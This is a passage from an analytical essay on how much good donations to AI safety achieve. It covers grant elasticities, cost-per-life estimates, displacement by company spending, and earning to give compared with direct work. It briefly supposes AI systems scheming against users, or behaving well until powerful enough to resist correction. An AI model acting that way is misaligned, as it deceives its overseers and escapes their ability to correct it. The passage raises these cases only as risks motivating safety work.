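The real number may be much lower. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) matched US patents from 1970 to 2019 with stock-market estimates of their value. When the average value of patents in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents there rose by only 0.14%, or 0.07% in the years since 1996. If 0.14 were a wage elasticity, only 12% of the extra money for pay would buy extra labour, and c would drop to 0.27 in the first year of the example. That is probably too pessimistic for AI safety,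 because a patent's value is not a salary, and more people can change fields over several years than in one.

Donors can also try to attract scientists from other subjects. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated the cost of this using NIH calls for proposals that set aside money for narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children. Myers measured how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the topic of a call, then looked at who applied and how much money was on offer. If scientists apply for topics far from their earlier work only when the grants are large, the size of those grants indicates how much money it takes to get them to switch.

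Getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year. Yet one standard deviation is a small change. In Myers's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine on the same species would be a closely matched next project, and a project on a DNA vaccine against the monkey counterpart of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away.

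Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%. Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of a grant differed because of unrelated budget limits. Grant winners published more and moved closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded within four to five years. The targeted calls also seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

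These numbers apply only loosely to AI safety. The $4 million is for a laboratory, where a single piece of equipment often costs over $100,000, whereas a machine-learning researcher can move to safety with much the same tools. The move is harder for mathematicians, whom Tsimerman's institute hopes to attract. The bigger difference is that AI companies want many of the same people. The Counterfactual says, without giving a source, that most senior machine-learning researchers working on AI capabilities at these companies earn $500,000 to $1 million a year, and it proposes that safety organisations offer about as much. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer but won't match the company shares that leading AI laboratories give their staff.

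Raising salaries to compete can be expensive even if it works. A nonprofit that pays 40 researchers $300,000 each, for example, might raise everyone's pay to $500,000 and attract 10 more people from AI companies. Its annual wage bill would rise from $12 million to $25 million, or $1.3 million for each new researcher. The higher pay may also stop some of the original 40 from leaving, which would make the raise a better deal.

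Romer (2001) argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that paying for more research does little good if universities don't train more scientists, and proposed programmes to increase the supply. This gives AI safety donors a reason to fund training and junior posts alongside large research grants.

### Proposals for spending billions

New institutes are an obvious way to spend large sums. Resolution argues that one large organisation can bring good researchers together, share the cost of strong security, and combine ideas that small groups would develop separately. Its main evidence is that its two founding teams found their research fitted together well, which is promising but limited. Six grants the size of Resolution's would use almost $1 billion, but each institute would need its own group of experienced leaders.

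Many small grants would spread the risk, but they use up money slowly. UK AISI announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project along with £27 million in total funding. Even if all the money went to those 60 grants, they would average £450,000 each. A donor spending $1 billion a year would have to make well over a thousand grants of that size annually.

The blog The Counterfactual would put much of the money into mass communication instead. It argues that research can't absorb billions because only a few thousand people work on AI risk, while the film and advertising industries already exist and can start at once. A blockbuster costs $200–300 million to make and market, and a 30-second Super Bowl ad slot costs $10 million. The blog also cites the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll, in which 24% of voters picked AI as an important issue and 84% picked the cost of living.

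There is good evidence that money can buy attention, but not that it can do so reliably. *The AI Doc*, a film about AI with an Oscar-winning director, made $713,480 in US cinemas, or about 64,000 tickets. *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media, reached 100 million households because Netflix promoted it to its subscribers. The evidence that attention changes policy is much weaker. The Counterfactual's best example is Ronald Reagan, who said the television film *The Day After* had affected his thinking on nuclear disarmament. Before paying for a blockbuster, a donor could test messages on random groups of people and check whether their views are any different months later.

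Computing power is easier to buy quickly. Donors spend so little compared with AI companies that they barely affect prices, so almost every extra dollar buys more computing. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, which suggests that a lack of computing power holds some of them back. But researchers still have to design useful experiments, and money can't always buy access to the best models. Resolution expects AI companies to keep some of these models from the public for long periods, and perhaps to share them only with outside groups that have very good security.

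The most ambitious proposal is to fund research done by AI systems. Resolution set out to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much if it can show that AI systems can successfully pursue many lines of research in parallel. If this works, the field could absorb much more money, because donors can buy more AI labour without waiting years for people to train.

There is strong evidence that AI systems can do parts of this work. Resolution cites the coding agents that have been able to run experiments since late 2025, and an AI system's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. AI systems have since proved much harder results. But alignment researchers also have to decide which theorems and experiments matter, and mistakes in that judgement can be very hard to catch. Resolution says it is not confident that automated research will work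 in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming against their users.

If people have to check the results, their time could become the limit again. A team that can properly check ten results a week gains little from paying for a hundred. Resolution hopes to let each researcher oversee more AI work by using mathematical theory and experiments to filter out bad ideas.

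## Estimating how much risk a donation removes

Even when a gift pays for extra work, the donor needs to know how much good that work does. For existential risk, the usual method is to estimate how much the gift lowers the probability of a catastrophe, then multiply by what the catastrophe would destroy. Donors have to rely on a chain of judgements because nobody can test the answer. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a forum post written for the charity assessor SoGive, notes that a randomised trial would need several copies of the world.

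### From the chance of catastrophe to the effect of a dollar

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists public estimates of the chance of catastrophe that range from under 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to over 95%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. A group of forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

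Growiec and Prettner break the risk into steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, they may still go wrong later, in a way that nobody can correct, with probability p₄. The total risk is:

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If every step has a probability of 50%, the total is 19%. If alignment research then halves p₃, the total falls only to 16%, because more systems start with good goals but half of those still go wrong later. A donor who funds work on one step therefore can't assume that the total risk will fall in proportion.

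The next step is to judge how much of the risk more work could remove. Jones assumes half, but has no data to support this. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. In a scenario with a 75% risk of catastrophe, this cuts the risk to 51%. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built from risk judgements, not as estimates. Donors also can't buy that change, because the company decides how to use its computers.

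The effect also depends on how much the field already spends. Funders tend to pick the best projects first, so a common assumption is that every doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion a year then helps as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If each doubling removes k of risk and the field spends S dollars a year, the marginal dollar removes:

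k / (S × ln 2)

Here ln 2 is about 0.69. This curve can only be right over a limited range, because it implies that the first dollars are infinitely valuable and that enough spending would remove more risk than exists. A field might also achieve almost nothing until it reaches a certain size, in which case the marginal dollar could become more valuable for a while as the field grows.

### An illustrative example

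To illustrate the method, suppose that doubling a year's spending on AI safety removes 0.5 percentage points of risk. This would be true, for example, if the risk were 10% and each doubling removed a twentieth of it.

At a funding level of $2 billion a year, slightly more than donors may give in 2026, the marginal dollar then lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 3.6 × 10⁻¹². A $10 million gift lowers it by about 0.0036 percentage points, which is about a 1 in 28,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, the gift saves about 290,000 lives in expectation, at about $35 per life.

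| Risk removed by each doubling | Cost per expected life if the field spends $200 million a year | Cost per expected life if the field spends $2 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | $3.50 | $35 |
| 0.05 percentage points | $35 | $350 |
| 0.005 percentage points | $350 | $3,500 |

A marginal dollar removes ten times as much risk when the field spends $200 million as when it spends $2 billion, because it is ten times as large a share of the total. If each doubling of spending removes only a hundredth as much risk as first assumed, the cost rises to $3,500 per life, close to the roughly $5,000 that *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* gives for saving a life through global health charities. The two options cost the same per life when each doubling removes about 0.0035 percentage points of risk.

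Whether a doubling of yearly donations could remove 0.5 percentage points of risk depends on the total risk. Donations have doubled more than seven times since 2017, so at that rate the risk would be nearly four points higher if they had stayed at their 2017 level. Someone who thinks the risk was never above 1% can't accept this. If each doubling instead removes a twentieth of the total risk, the cost per life at $2 billion a year is about $910 for a risk of 0.38% and about $35,000 for LeCun's estimate of 0.01%. At $35,000, a donor who cares only about people alive today would do better to buy malaria nets.

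The example also assumes that doubling the field's spending for one year is enough to remove the 0.5 points. If the higher spending has to last five years, a one-off gift removes a fifth as much risk and costs $173 per life. Using an additional share of 0.8 to allow for displacement would raise the original $35 per life to $43. Multiplying by the conversion share is correct only if the curve describes the amount of work done, because a curve that describes spending already includes the money that goes on higher pay.

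A life saved in this calculation may also gain fewer years than one saved by a malaria net. Jones points out that an average American aged 40, with about 40 years left, would lose only 30 of them in a catastrophe ten years from now. A small child saved from malaria may gain about twice as many. This difference matters much less than the uncertainty about the effect of a doubling.

### What others have estimated

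Forum writers often give the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). With eight billion people alive, a one-basis-point reduction saves 800,000 lives in expectation. The table converts several figures reported in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* and includes the example above for comparison.

| Estimate | What it measures | Dollars per basis point | Dollars per expected life |
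|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | Cost of removing risk | 28 million | 35 |
| Funding technical AI safety researchers | Cost of removing risk | 1.8 million to 1.25 billion | 2 to 1,600 |
| Forum user Linch, judging the available grants by gut feeling | Fair price for a donor | 100 million to 1 billion | 125 to 1,250 |
| All existential-risk money, divided by all existential risk | Price that donors should gladly pay | 5.4 million | 7 |
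| Forum user Khorton, using the cost of saving lives now | Most that a donor should pay | 3.5 billion | 4,400 |
| Open Philanthropy, valuing a saved world at $200 trillion | Benefit of removing risk | 20 billion | 25,000 |

The estimate for researchers assumes that the AI safety community has removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of risk. It also assumes that the community has 300 to 10,000 people, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year, with an average career so far of three to seven years. Dividing the total cost by the risk removed gives the cost per percentage point. The resulting range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much the community has achieved. In an editor's note, SoGive suspects that several of these inputs are off, including the community's size, which may be smaller.

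Dividing in this way gives the average effect of a person or dollar, not the effect of the next one. Donors gave $9 million in 2017. If the curve in the example held from then onwards, the next dollar would now do about a fifth as much as the average dollar.

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* warns donors not to confuse what something is worth with what they should pay for it. The post gives the example of headphones that are worth at least $6,000 to their owner, who can buy excellent ones for under $500. Similarly, Open Philanthropy has $20 billion, but spending $10 billion to remove a basis point of risk would be a poor choice if another grant could do so for $100 million. The post also estimates an upper limit by imagining a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and eliminates a 100% risk. That project would cost around $3 billion per basis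 point, so a grant that looks more expensive is probably very inefficient.

Funders seldom publish estimates of how much risk a donation removes. A commenter on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* says that large grantmakers will get money whether or not they publish their analyses, and that publishing only exposes them to risk. Outsiders are left to make their own estimates. *Introducing Impact List* ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by expected lives saved, using a cost per life for each of 28 cause areas. The evidence easily allows changing the figure for AI safety by a factor of a hundred, which could reorder the top of such a list.

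### What society should spend

Economists usually ask instead how much a whole country should pay to reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit rules that US agencies use. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They argue that it would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount the total by 7% a year for ten years. The package is then worth at least $646 billion to Americans alone.

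This works out at up to $40 billion per basis point, over a thousand times the price in the illustrative example, and the package still passes the test. A government can justify spending that would be a poor choice for a donor, because the government's alternatives include things like road improvements, which also cost millions of dollars per life saved. Most of the package is for biosecurity, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety. Shulman and Thornley don't separately estimate how much risk the AI safety spending removes, so their result is little help in judging an AI safety grant.

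Jones's model covers AI alone. In it, people give up some consumption for ten years to lower a one-time risk of extinction. They should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and a life is worth $10 million. Jones finds that the best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP a year. The average over 10 million simulations with different assumptions is 8.1%, although in 33.1% of them the best amount is zero. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's more cautious conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or over $310 billion a year.

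The 15.8% figure seems inconsistent with Jones's premises. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $134,000 per American. In the model, it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per American at $10 million a life. The cause seems to be mismatched units, since the model counts income in ten-year periods but the value of life in years of consumption. With matching units, the first dollar spent in the baseline case would bring about 40 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend would be zero. The simulations probably have the same problem.

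Society may still have reason to spend money on AI safety. Jones assumes that spending a full year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. If $31 billion could do the same, Jones's method with matching units would imply that Americans should spend roughly $250 billion over the decade, more than ten times what AI safety would receive from donors at the 2026 rate. So the case for more public spending depends mostly on how effective the work is, which is also what donors know least about.

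Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner acting for humanity would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, but they assume that the payment removes the risk entirely instead of estimating how much it would remove. They also ask how much extinction risk the planner would accept in return for much faster economic growth. The answer depends heavily on a parameter for risk aversion. When it is 1, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. At 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%, and at 2 it is about 0.001%.

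A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) objected that charities can save a life for about $5,000, far less than the $10 million in Jones's model. The criticism is fair for a donor, because a calculation at $10 million a life can show that a government spends too little on AI safety, but not that AI safety is a better use of a gift than malaria nets. The donor needs an estimate of the price, like the $35 in the example, even though it is uncertain.

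### Work that companies would do anyway

Some people in the field doubt the price estimates because donations may replace safety spending that AI companies would have done themselves. These companies have commercial reasons to make their products safer, such as protecting their reputation and avoiding lawsuits. A company that wants to maximise profit will spend on safety until another dollar there earns no more than a dollar spent on making its AI more capable, a balance the doubters call an equilibrium. If a donor pays for safety work that the company would have bought, the company can spend what it saves on capabilities.

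This kind of displacement is unusually bad because the displaced money does harm. Suppose that for every dollar donated, a company moves 80 cents of its own money from safety to capabilities, and that each dollar moved does half as much harm as a dollar of safety work does good. The gift's additional share is then 1 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the gift makes things slightly worse.

A second version of the argument concerns governments and the public. Visible accidents make people demand more safety, and they demand less when accidents become rarer. Work that prevents small accidents might therefore delay rules that would have prevented a large one. If so, the benefit of that work could be close to zero even when no company would have paid for it.

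Both versions depend on the kind of work. A company has good reason to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, so a donor should leave that to the company. It has far less reason to pay for research that helps its rivals just as much, or that protects people who will never be its customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because it has large upfront costs and its benefits spill over to others. Companies also have little reason to pay for ways to verify an international treaty, or for campaigns for stricter regulation.

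The second version is a weaker reason to withhold money. Accidents hurt people, and governments may not respond to them with good rules. Some failures may give no useful warning, for example if an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction. Still, a donor can reasonably ask of any project whether a company would have done the work within a few months, and whether it fixes a problem or only makes it harder to see.

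Safety research can also speed up AI directly. Methods that make a system follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, which attracts customers and investment. In Gan's model, a regulator who doesn't yet know how well safety research works loses little by committing a fixed share of computing power to it, but uncertainty about how much the research also advances AI matters more. Some early gifts in the field may have done harm, and a donor can account for that possibility by assigning it a probability. If a doubling has a 70% chance of removing 0.5 percentage points of risk and a 30% chance of adding as much, the expected reduction is 0.2 points and the cost rises from $35 to $87 per life. At even odds, the expected benefit is zero, however many lives are at stake.

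### Guesses, small chances and future people

The $35 comes from multiplying guesses and deserves little trust. The calculation still has some use, though many people would call it worthless, because it shows what choosing AI safety or malaria nets implies, and a donor who refuses to guess still has to choose. Anyone who prefers the nets for the sake of people alive today would need to believe that a doubling removes less than about 0.0035 points, or that the work is about as likely to do harm as good.

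A donor who averages the three rows of the earlier table, treating them as equally likely, should expect a doubling to remove 0.185 points, which gives $94 per life at $2 billion a year. But 90% of that expected benefit comes from the most optimistic row, so the estimate depends almost entirely on whether that row deserves a one-in-three chance. A donor who compares many projects this way will tend to choose those with the most exaggerated numbers.

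For most grants, it is better to measure intermediate results than the reduction in risk itself. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests estimating results such as useful research papers, and comparing fellows who barely got into a training programme with applicants who barely missed out. This comparison can show whether the programme changes what people go on to do, but not how much risk it removes.

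Another objection is that we shouldn't base decisions on tiny probabilities of vast benefits. If we did, a stranger could get our money by promising a large enough reward, however unlikely they were to deliver it. The $10 million gift in the example has a 99.996% chance of not preventing a catastrophe, and some donors will reasonably prefer a gift that almost certainly saves 2,000 children.

However, a 1 in 28,000 chance is large enough to take seriously. People take precautions against dangers of about that size, and Shulman and Thornley estimate that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster within a decade. Under the example's assumptions, a larger gift that added $1 billion to the field's $2 billion would have a 1 in 340 chance of preventing the catastrophe. It would be strange to approve of that gift but reject each of the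 hundred $10 million gifts that could make it up. The objection is much stronger against arguments that rely on trillions of future people to make up for a one-in-a-trillion chance of success.

The example counts only people alive now, so it also works for those who deny that we have any reason to ensure that future people exist, or who think such people should count for less. Shulman and Thornley don't rely on future generations either. They argue against treating the absence of those generations as an overwhelming loss, because governments would then have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk. Their package passes the cost-benefit test even when they count only Americans alive today, who would receive about 80% of the American life-years it saves.

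Counting future people would make existential-risk work look much better compared with malaria nets. It would matter little when choosing between two ways of preventing the same AI catastrophe, because it multiplies the value of both by the same number. It matters more for projects that protect few people now but could help humanity recover, such as Shulman and Thornley's example of a refuge designed to help rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe. A donor who cares only about people alive today would see little value in such a refuge.

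## Donating compared with working in the field

Earning to give means taking or keeping a well-paid job to donate much of the income. The alternative is direct work, which means working in the field as a researcher, policy analyst, founder, manager or grantmaker.

80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* illustrates the case for donating with a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and volunteers for a charity, doing work worth the minimum wage. If the lawyer replaced an hour of volunteering with an hour of legal work and donated the fee, the charity could pay about 100 people to each do an hour of the work the lawyer had been volunteering to do.

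### Where the idea came from

In the 18th century, John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told his followers to gain, save and give all they could. Friedrich Engels helped manage a textile business partly to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*.

The modern version owes a lot to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that failing to give to famine relief is like walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. His argument inspired many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked 29 of the movement's leaders how they first got involved, and eight named Singer, who was mentioned more often than anyone else.

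William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours in 2011, applied this thinking to careers. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Earning to give* outlines his 2014 argument that pay varies a great deal between careers, that money can go to whichever cause needs it most, and that a charity worker usually does only slightly more good than the person who would otherwise have had the job.

80,000 Hours says people who earn to give typically donate 20–50% of their salary, and it recommends earning to give only in jobs that are harmless or useful in themselves. Its main example is Jeff Kaufman, then a software engineer at Google. In its illustration, he earns $250,000 and donates $125,000, almost enough to pay two nonprofit chief executives $65,000 each, a typical salary at the time. Kaufman left Google in 2022 for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which is developing a way to detect new pandemics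 in wastewater, and he now expects to do more good through that work than through donations.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule can compare the two options for AI safety. Giving does more good than direct work when:

G × a × c ÷ K > q

Here G is the yearly gift, a is the share of its value that remains after displacement, c is the share of the money that becomes extra work, and K is the cost of one researcher for a year, including overheads. The left side is therefore the number of extra researcher-years the gift buys. On the right, q is how much the person would add by working in the field, compared with a researcher the gift would fund. It should exclude anything someone else would have done in the same job.

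If K is $300,000, a is 0.8, c is 0.5 and q is 1, the break-even gift is $750,000 a year. A gift of $10 million buys about 13 researcher-years, and a gift of $100,000 buys about seven weeks of one researcher's time. The table shows how the break-even gift changes with c and q.

| Share of money that becomes extra work (c) | Easily replaced worker (q = 0.2) | Equal to a funded researcher (q = 1) | Exceptional worker (q = 10) |
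|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $150,000 | $750,000 | $7.5 million |
| 0.25 | $300,000 | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| 0.1 | $750,000 | $3.75 million | $37.5 million |

In *Could this be an unusually good time to Earn To Give?*, The Sailor (2025), a military officer, weighed a finance job paying £250,000 a year, which seemed within reach, against the main alternative of managing operations at a nonprofit. One commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that tax and living costs would leave about £110,000 to give. Another pointed out that UK donations are tax-deductible, which raises the possible gift to about £185,000, or roughly $240,000. Under the assumptions above, that gift would fund 0.32 researcher-years, so the finance job would be the better choice only if the officer's work at the nonprofit added less than about a third as much as a funded researcher's.

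The $300,000 for K is an assumption, with little public evidence to check it against. The forum estimate of what safety researchers achieve, discussed earlier, used $70,000 to $150,000 per person. Abramovitch said that £110,000, about $140,000, usually pays for less than one full-time employee at an AI safety organisation, because salary is only part of the cost. Another commenter thought it would pay for at least one. With the other values unchanged, the break-even gift is $375,000 if K is $150,000. If K is $1 million, roughly the top of the usual pay range for senior researchers at AI companies, the break-even gift is $2.5 million.

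G is easy to overstate because it should include only the money a person would stop giving if they changed jobs. Someone who earns $2 million a year and gives away half would have a G of $1 million if they had no savings. A founder who has sold a company for $500 million can give the same amount with or without a job, so their G is close to zero and the rule gives them little reason to avoid direct work.

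The rule also treats the well-paid job as neither helpful nor harmful. If the job does harm, the donor should subtract that harm from the value of the gift. However, 80,000 Hours advises against taking harmful jobs even when the donations seem to outweigh the damage.

### Whether someone else would do the job

A person is replaceable in a job to the extent that someone else would do it about as well. A good researcher who beats an almost equally good applicant adds very little to the organisation that hires them. But the runner-up may then take another AI safety job, displacing another applicant, and so on. If this chain ends with someone filling a job that would have stayed empty, the field gains a whole worker. The field gains only the small improvement at each step if the chain ends with someone leaving it.

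Applicants outnumber jobs. In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), 80,000 Hours put the success rate for applications to effective altruism groups at under 10%, with perhaps 20 to 40 openings a year. Even so, an employer can turn down hundreds of people and leave a job unfilled. After a hiring round in 2018, Luke Muehlhauser reported that Open Philanthropy usually couldn't tell which candidates would suit its research jobs until about two months into a paid trial.

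Alumni outcomes from training programmes can help indicate whether newcomers find work. Most MATS alumni go on to work in the field, and 10% of those who finished before 2025 co-founded organisations or companies there that are still active. In an earlier MATS survey, 54% of 72 alumni had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Only 46% of alumni answered the survey, and successful alumni may have been more willing to reply.

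These figures do not show who would have taken the jobs otherwise. The founders are the most likely to have added something, because they did not take a job that another applicant would have filled. Another 29% of the alumni surveyed were doing independent alignment research, which often depends on grants, so donors may determine whether these people can stay in the field.

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* provides the most direct evidence on replaceability. In it, 25 people at a meeting of leaders in effective altruism estimated how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and how much would make up for leaving the job empty. The averages were $88,737 and $272,222 for a junior job, and $455,278 and $1.45 million for a senior job.

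By these averages, hiring the first choice instead of the runner-up adds about a third of the value of filling the job. A q of one-third lowers the break-even gift from $750,000 to $250,000. The fraction is only a rough guide, because few of the people surveyed ran AI safety research groups and many found the questions hard.

Employing someone also uses money that could fund other work. If a person turns down a job and it stays empty, a funder can spend the $300,000 on something else, which buys half a researcher-year when c is 0.5. A salaried researcher whom nobody could replace therefore adds about 0.5 researcher-years, not 1, and the break-even gift falls to $375,000. If the field has more money than it can use, paying the salary displaces almost no other work, and q returns to 1. A rich person who works unpaid also avoids most of this cost.

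### Whether researchers are interchangeable

One year of work from the right person may be worth more than thirteen researcher-years. 80,000 Hours cites a claim that researchers' output varies 100-fold. It also gives an example of how management costs widen the gap between recruits. Suppose three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. After subtracting that cost, they would add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces 36% more than the second but adds five times as much net value.

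Funders have usually hired or supported the strongest people already, so extra money may go to weaker ones, which raises q for a proven researcher. But much of the variation in researchers' output can be seen only after they have done the work, and most people who expect to be ten times as good as a funded researcher will be wrong. In the 2024 survey, the median respondents valued senior hires at four to five times as much as junior ones. For someone who could fill a senior job that would otherwise stay empty, a q of 4 or 5 is easier to defend than 10 and puts the break-even gift at $3–3.75 million.

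High values of q are more plausible where a skill is rare. According to 80,000 Hours, Tom Milton, who runs a British hardware laboratory, estimates that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on ways to verify how AI chips are being used. These methods would let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. One more good engineer would increase that workforce by 2%, and a donor can't easily buy the same experience.

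Non-technical skills can be scarce too. In 2018, the skills that leaders in effective altruism most wanted were operations and management, and the 2024 respondents rated leadership and strategy at 6.8 out of 7. Todd told Qureshi (2026) that organisations still often report shortages in operations, including management, accounting and hiring. An entrepreneur who knows nothing about machine learning may therefore have a higher q than a recent graduate in the subject.

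80,000 Hours suggests asking an organisation whether it would prefer a person's work or a donation of, say, $30,000 a year. The answer can be useful, but an organisation that raises money easily will prefer the worker, while the donor could give the money to a group that needs it more.

### What leaders said a hire was worth

Larger surveys of leaders covered this question between 2017 and 2024. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked leaders at 17 organisations how much money would make up for a typical recent hire being unable to work for them or anyone else for three years. In 2018, it asked about "that person having to stop working for you or anyone" for the same period.

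The table gives the average answers, including those from 2024.

| Year | What the money would make up for | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Losing a recent hire for three years | $1.2 million | $7.6 million |
| 2018 | Losing a recent hire for three years | $1.05 million | $7.4 million |
| 2024 | Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| 2024 | Leaving the job empty | $272,222 | $1.45 million |
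| 2024 | An equally good person never joining the movement | $2.04 million | $7.31 million |

A few very high answers drove up the early averages. According to 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), removing one outlier cut the average for senior hires from $7.6 million to $3.6 million. The medians that year were $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. In 2018 they rose to $3 million for a senior hire and $450,000 for a junior one, or $1 million and $150,000 per year of work.

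80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) also reports 18 people's estimates of how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the effective altruism movement who could get a technical safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the research nonprofit MIRI. The median was $2.5 million, which covers a whole career because the person would otherwise never have joined the movement.

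Other answers also suggested that talent was scarcer than money. In 2017, leaders thought that doubling their funding would let them do 36% more good on average, while doubling their pool of good applicants would let them do 48% more. In 2018, they rated the shortage of talent at 2.8 and the shortage of money at 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Critics asked why organisations that valued staff so highly were hiring so slowly. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) acknowledged the puzzle and estimated that the organisations had hired perhaps 30 to 50 people in total over the previous year. Part of the explanation is that the survey asked about people whom the organisations had already found, trained and come to trust. Doing the same with a new recruit would take a lot of senior staff's time.

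80,000 Hours largely withdrew its support for the numbers in 2019. It thought the leaders had probably made mistakes, since most seemed to have spent only a couple of minutes on their answers. They could easily picture losing a colleague, but not everything they might do with a few million dollars or the time saved on management. The wording also ruled out the person working anywhere else, although people who leave one good organisation often join another.

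Leaders may also give a high answer because extra money is of little use to their organisation, not because their staff are especially valuable. If a group can already raise all it needs, an extra $1 million is nearly useless to it, and its leaders will demand an enormous sum for losing anyone. That is a reason not to donate to that group, but it is very little evidence about the value of donating elsewhere.

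The figures were not absurd, though. GiveWell then had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities. A recruit who made those grants 1% more effective would add the equivalent of $3 million over three years. The 2024 survey removed some of the earlier flaws by asking about the runner-up, and respondents gave much smaller figures.

### How the advice changed

In the early 2010s, many people understood effective altruism's message to be that good projects lacked money, and some took well-paid jobs as a result. The advice had changed by 2015. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) called for less earning to give and for more people to gain the skills for direct work. It said a cause has a "talent gap" when its main shortage is people with a particular skill.

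Readers often took this to mean that organisations would hire almost any capable person. *The career and the community* (2019) describes recent graduates who couldn't find jobs in effective altruism and became disillusioned. 80,000 Hours said in 2019 that it should have talked about specific skills instead of talent in general. Some readers also concluded that earning to give was a bad choice for almost everyone. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* objected that 80,000 Hours still considered it the best option for a substantial number of people.

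Money became much more plentiful in 2021. *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective* reports Todd's estimate that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. The movement was spending around $400 million a year, so the money would have lasted more than a century even without investment returns. A commenter on *Despite billions of extra funding* calculated that it would take 70,000 people on average incomes each giving 10% to match the $24 billion that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had pledged.

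Commenters there disagreed about what another donation could achieve. One argued that a research group might already have hired everyone worth hiring, so extra money would just replace part of next year's grant. Another replied that returns fall gradually across the whole movement, because some organisation can always do slightly more with extra money. The first view implies a very low c for direct gifts to such a group, and the second implies that a donor can avoid the problem by giving elsewhere.

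The surplus had social effects too. The head of a small organisation complained that potential donors wrongly assumed everything was already fully funded. Someone else thought the movement had once respected people for donating but now mostly told them to get a job in the field.

Much of this wealth disappeared when Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Organisations were still asking for more money in 2024. Rethink Priorities asked the leaders it surveyed how much more they could spend in a year before an extra dollar did less than half as much good as it did at the time. Their answers totalled $86 million, with a median of $5 million per organisation. These leaders also guessed that persuading rich people to get involved was 7.5 times as valuable as outreach at top universities, though some of them had been invited to the meeting because they worked in fundraising.

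By December 2025, people were expecting another funding surplus. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman predicted that gifts from Anthropic's staff might soon leave good projects limited more by capacity than by money. Kaufman had found at the Nucleic Acid Observatory that expanding a programme takes time, so gifts that help organisations prepare now seemed more valuable. A critic in *I need you to understand* thought parts of the movement were far too cavalier and recalled how much money FTX had wasted.

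### Doing both

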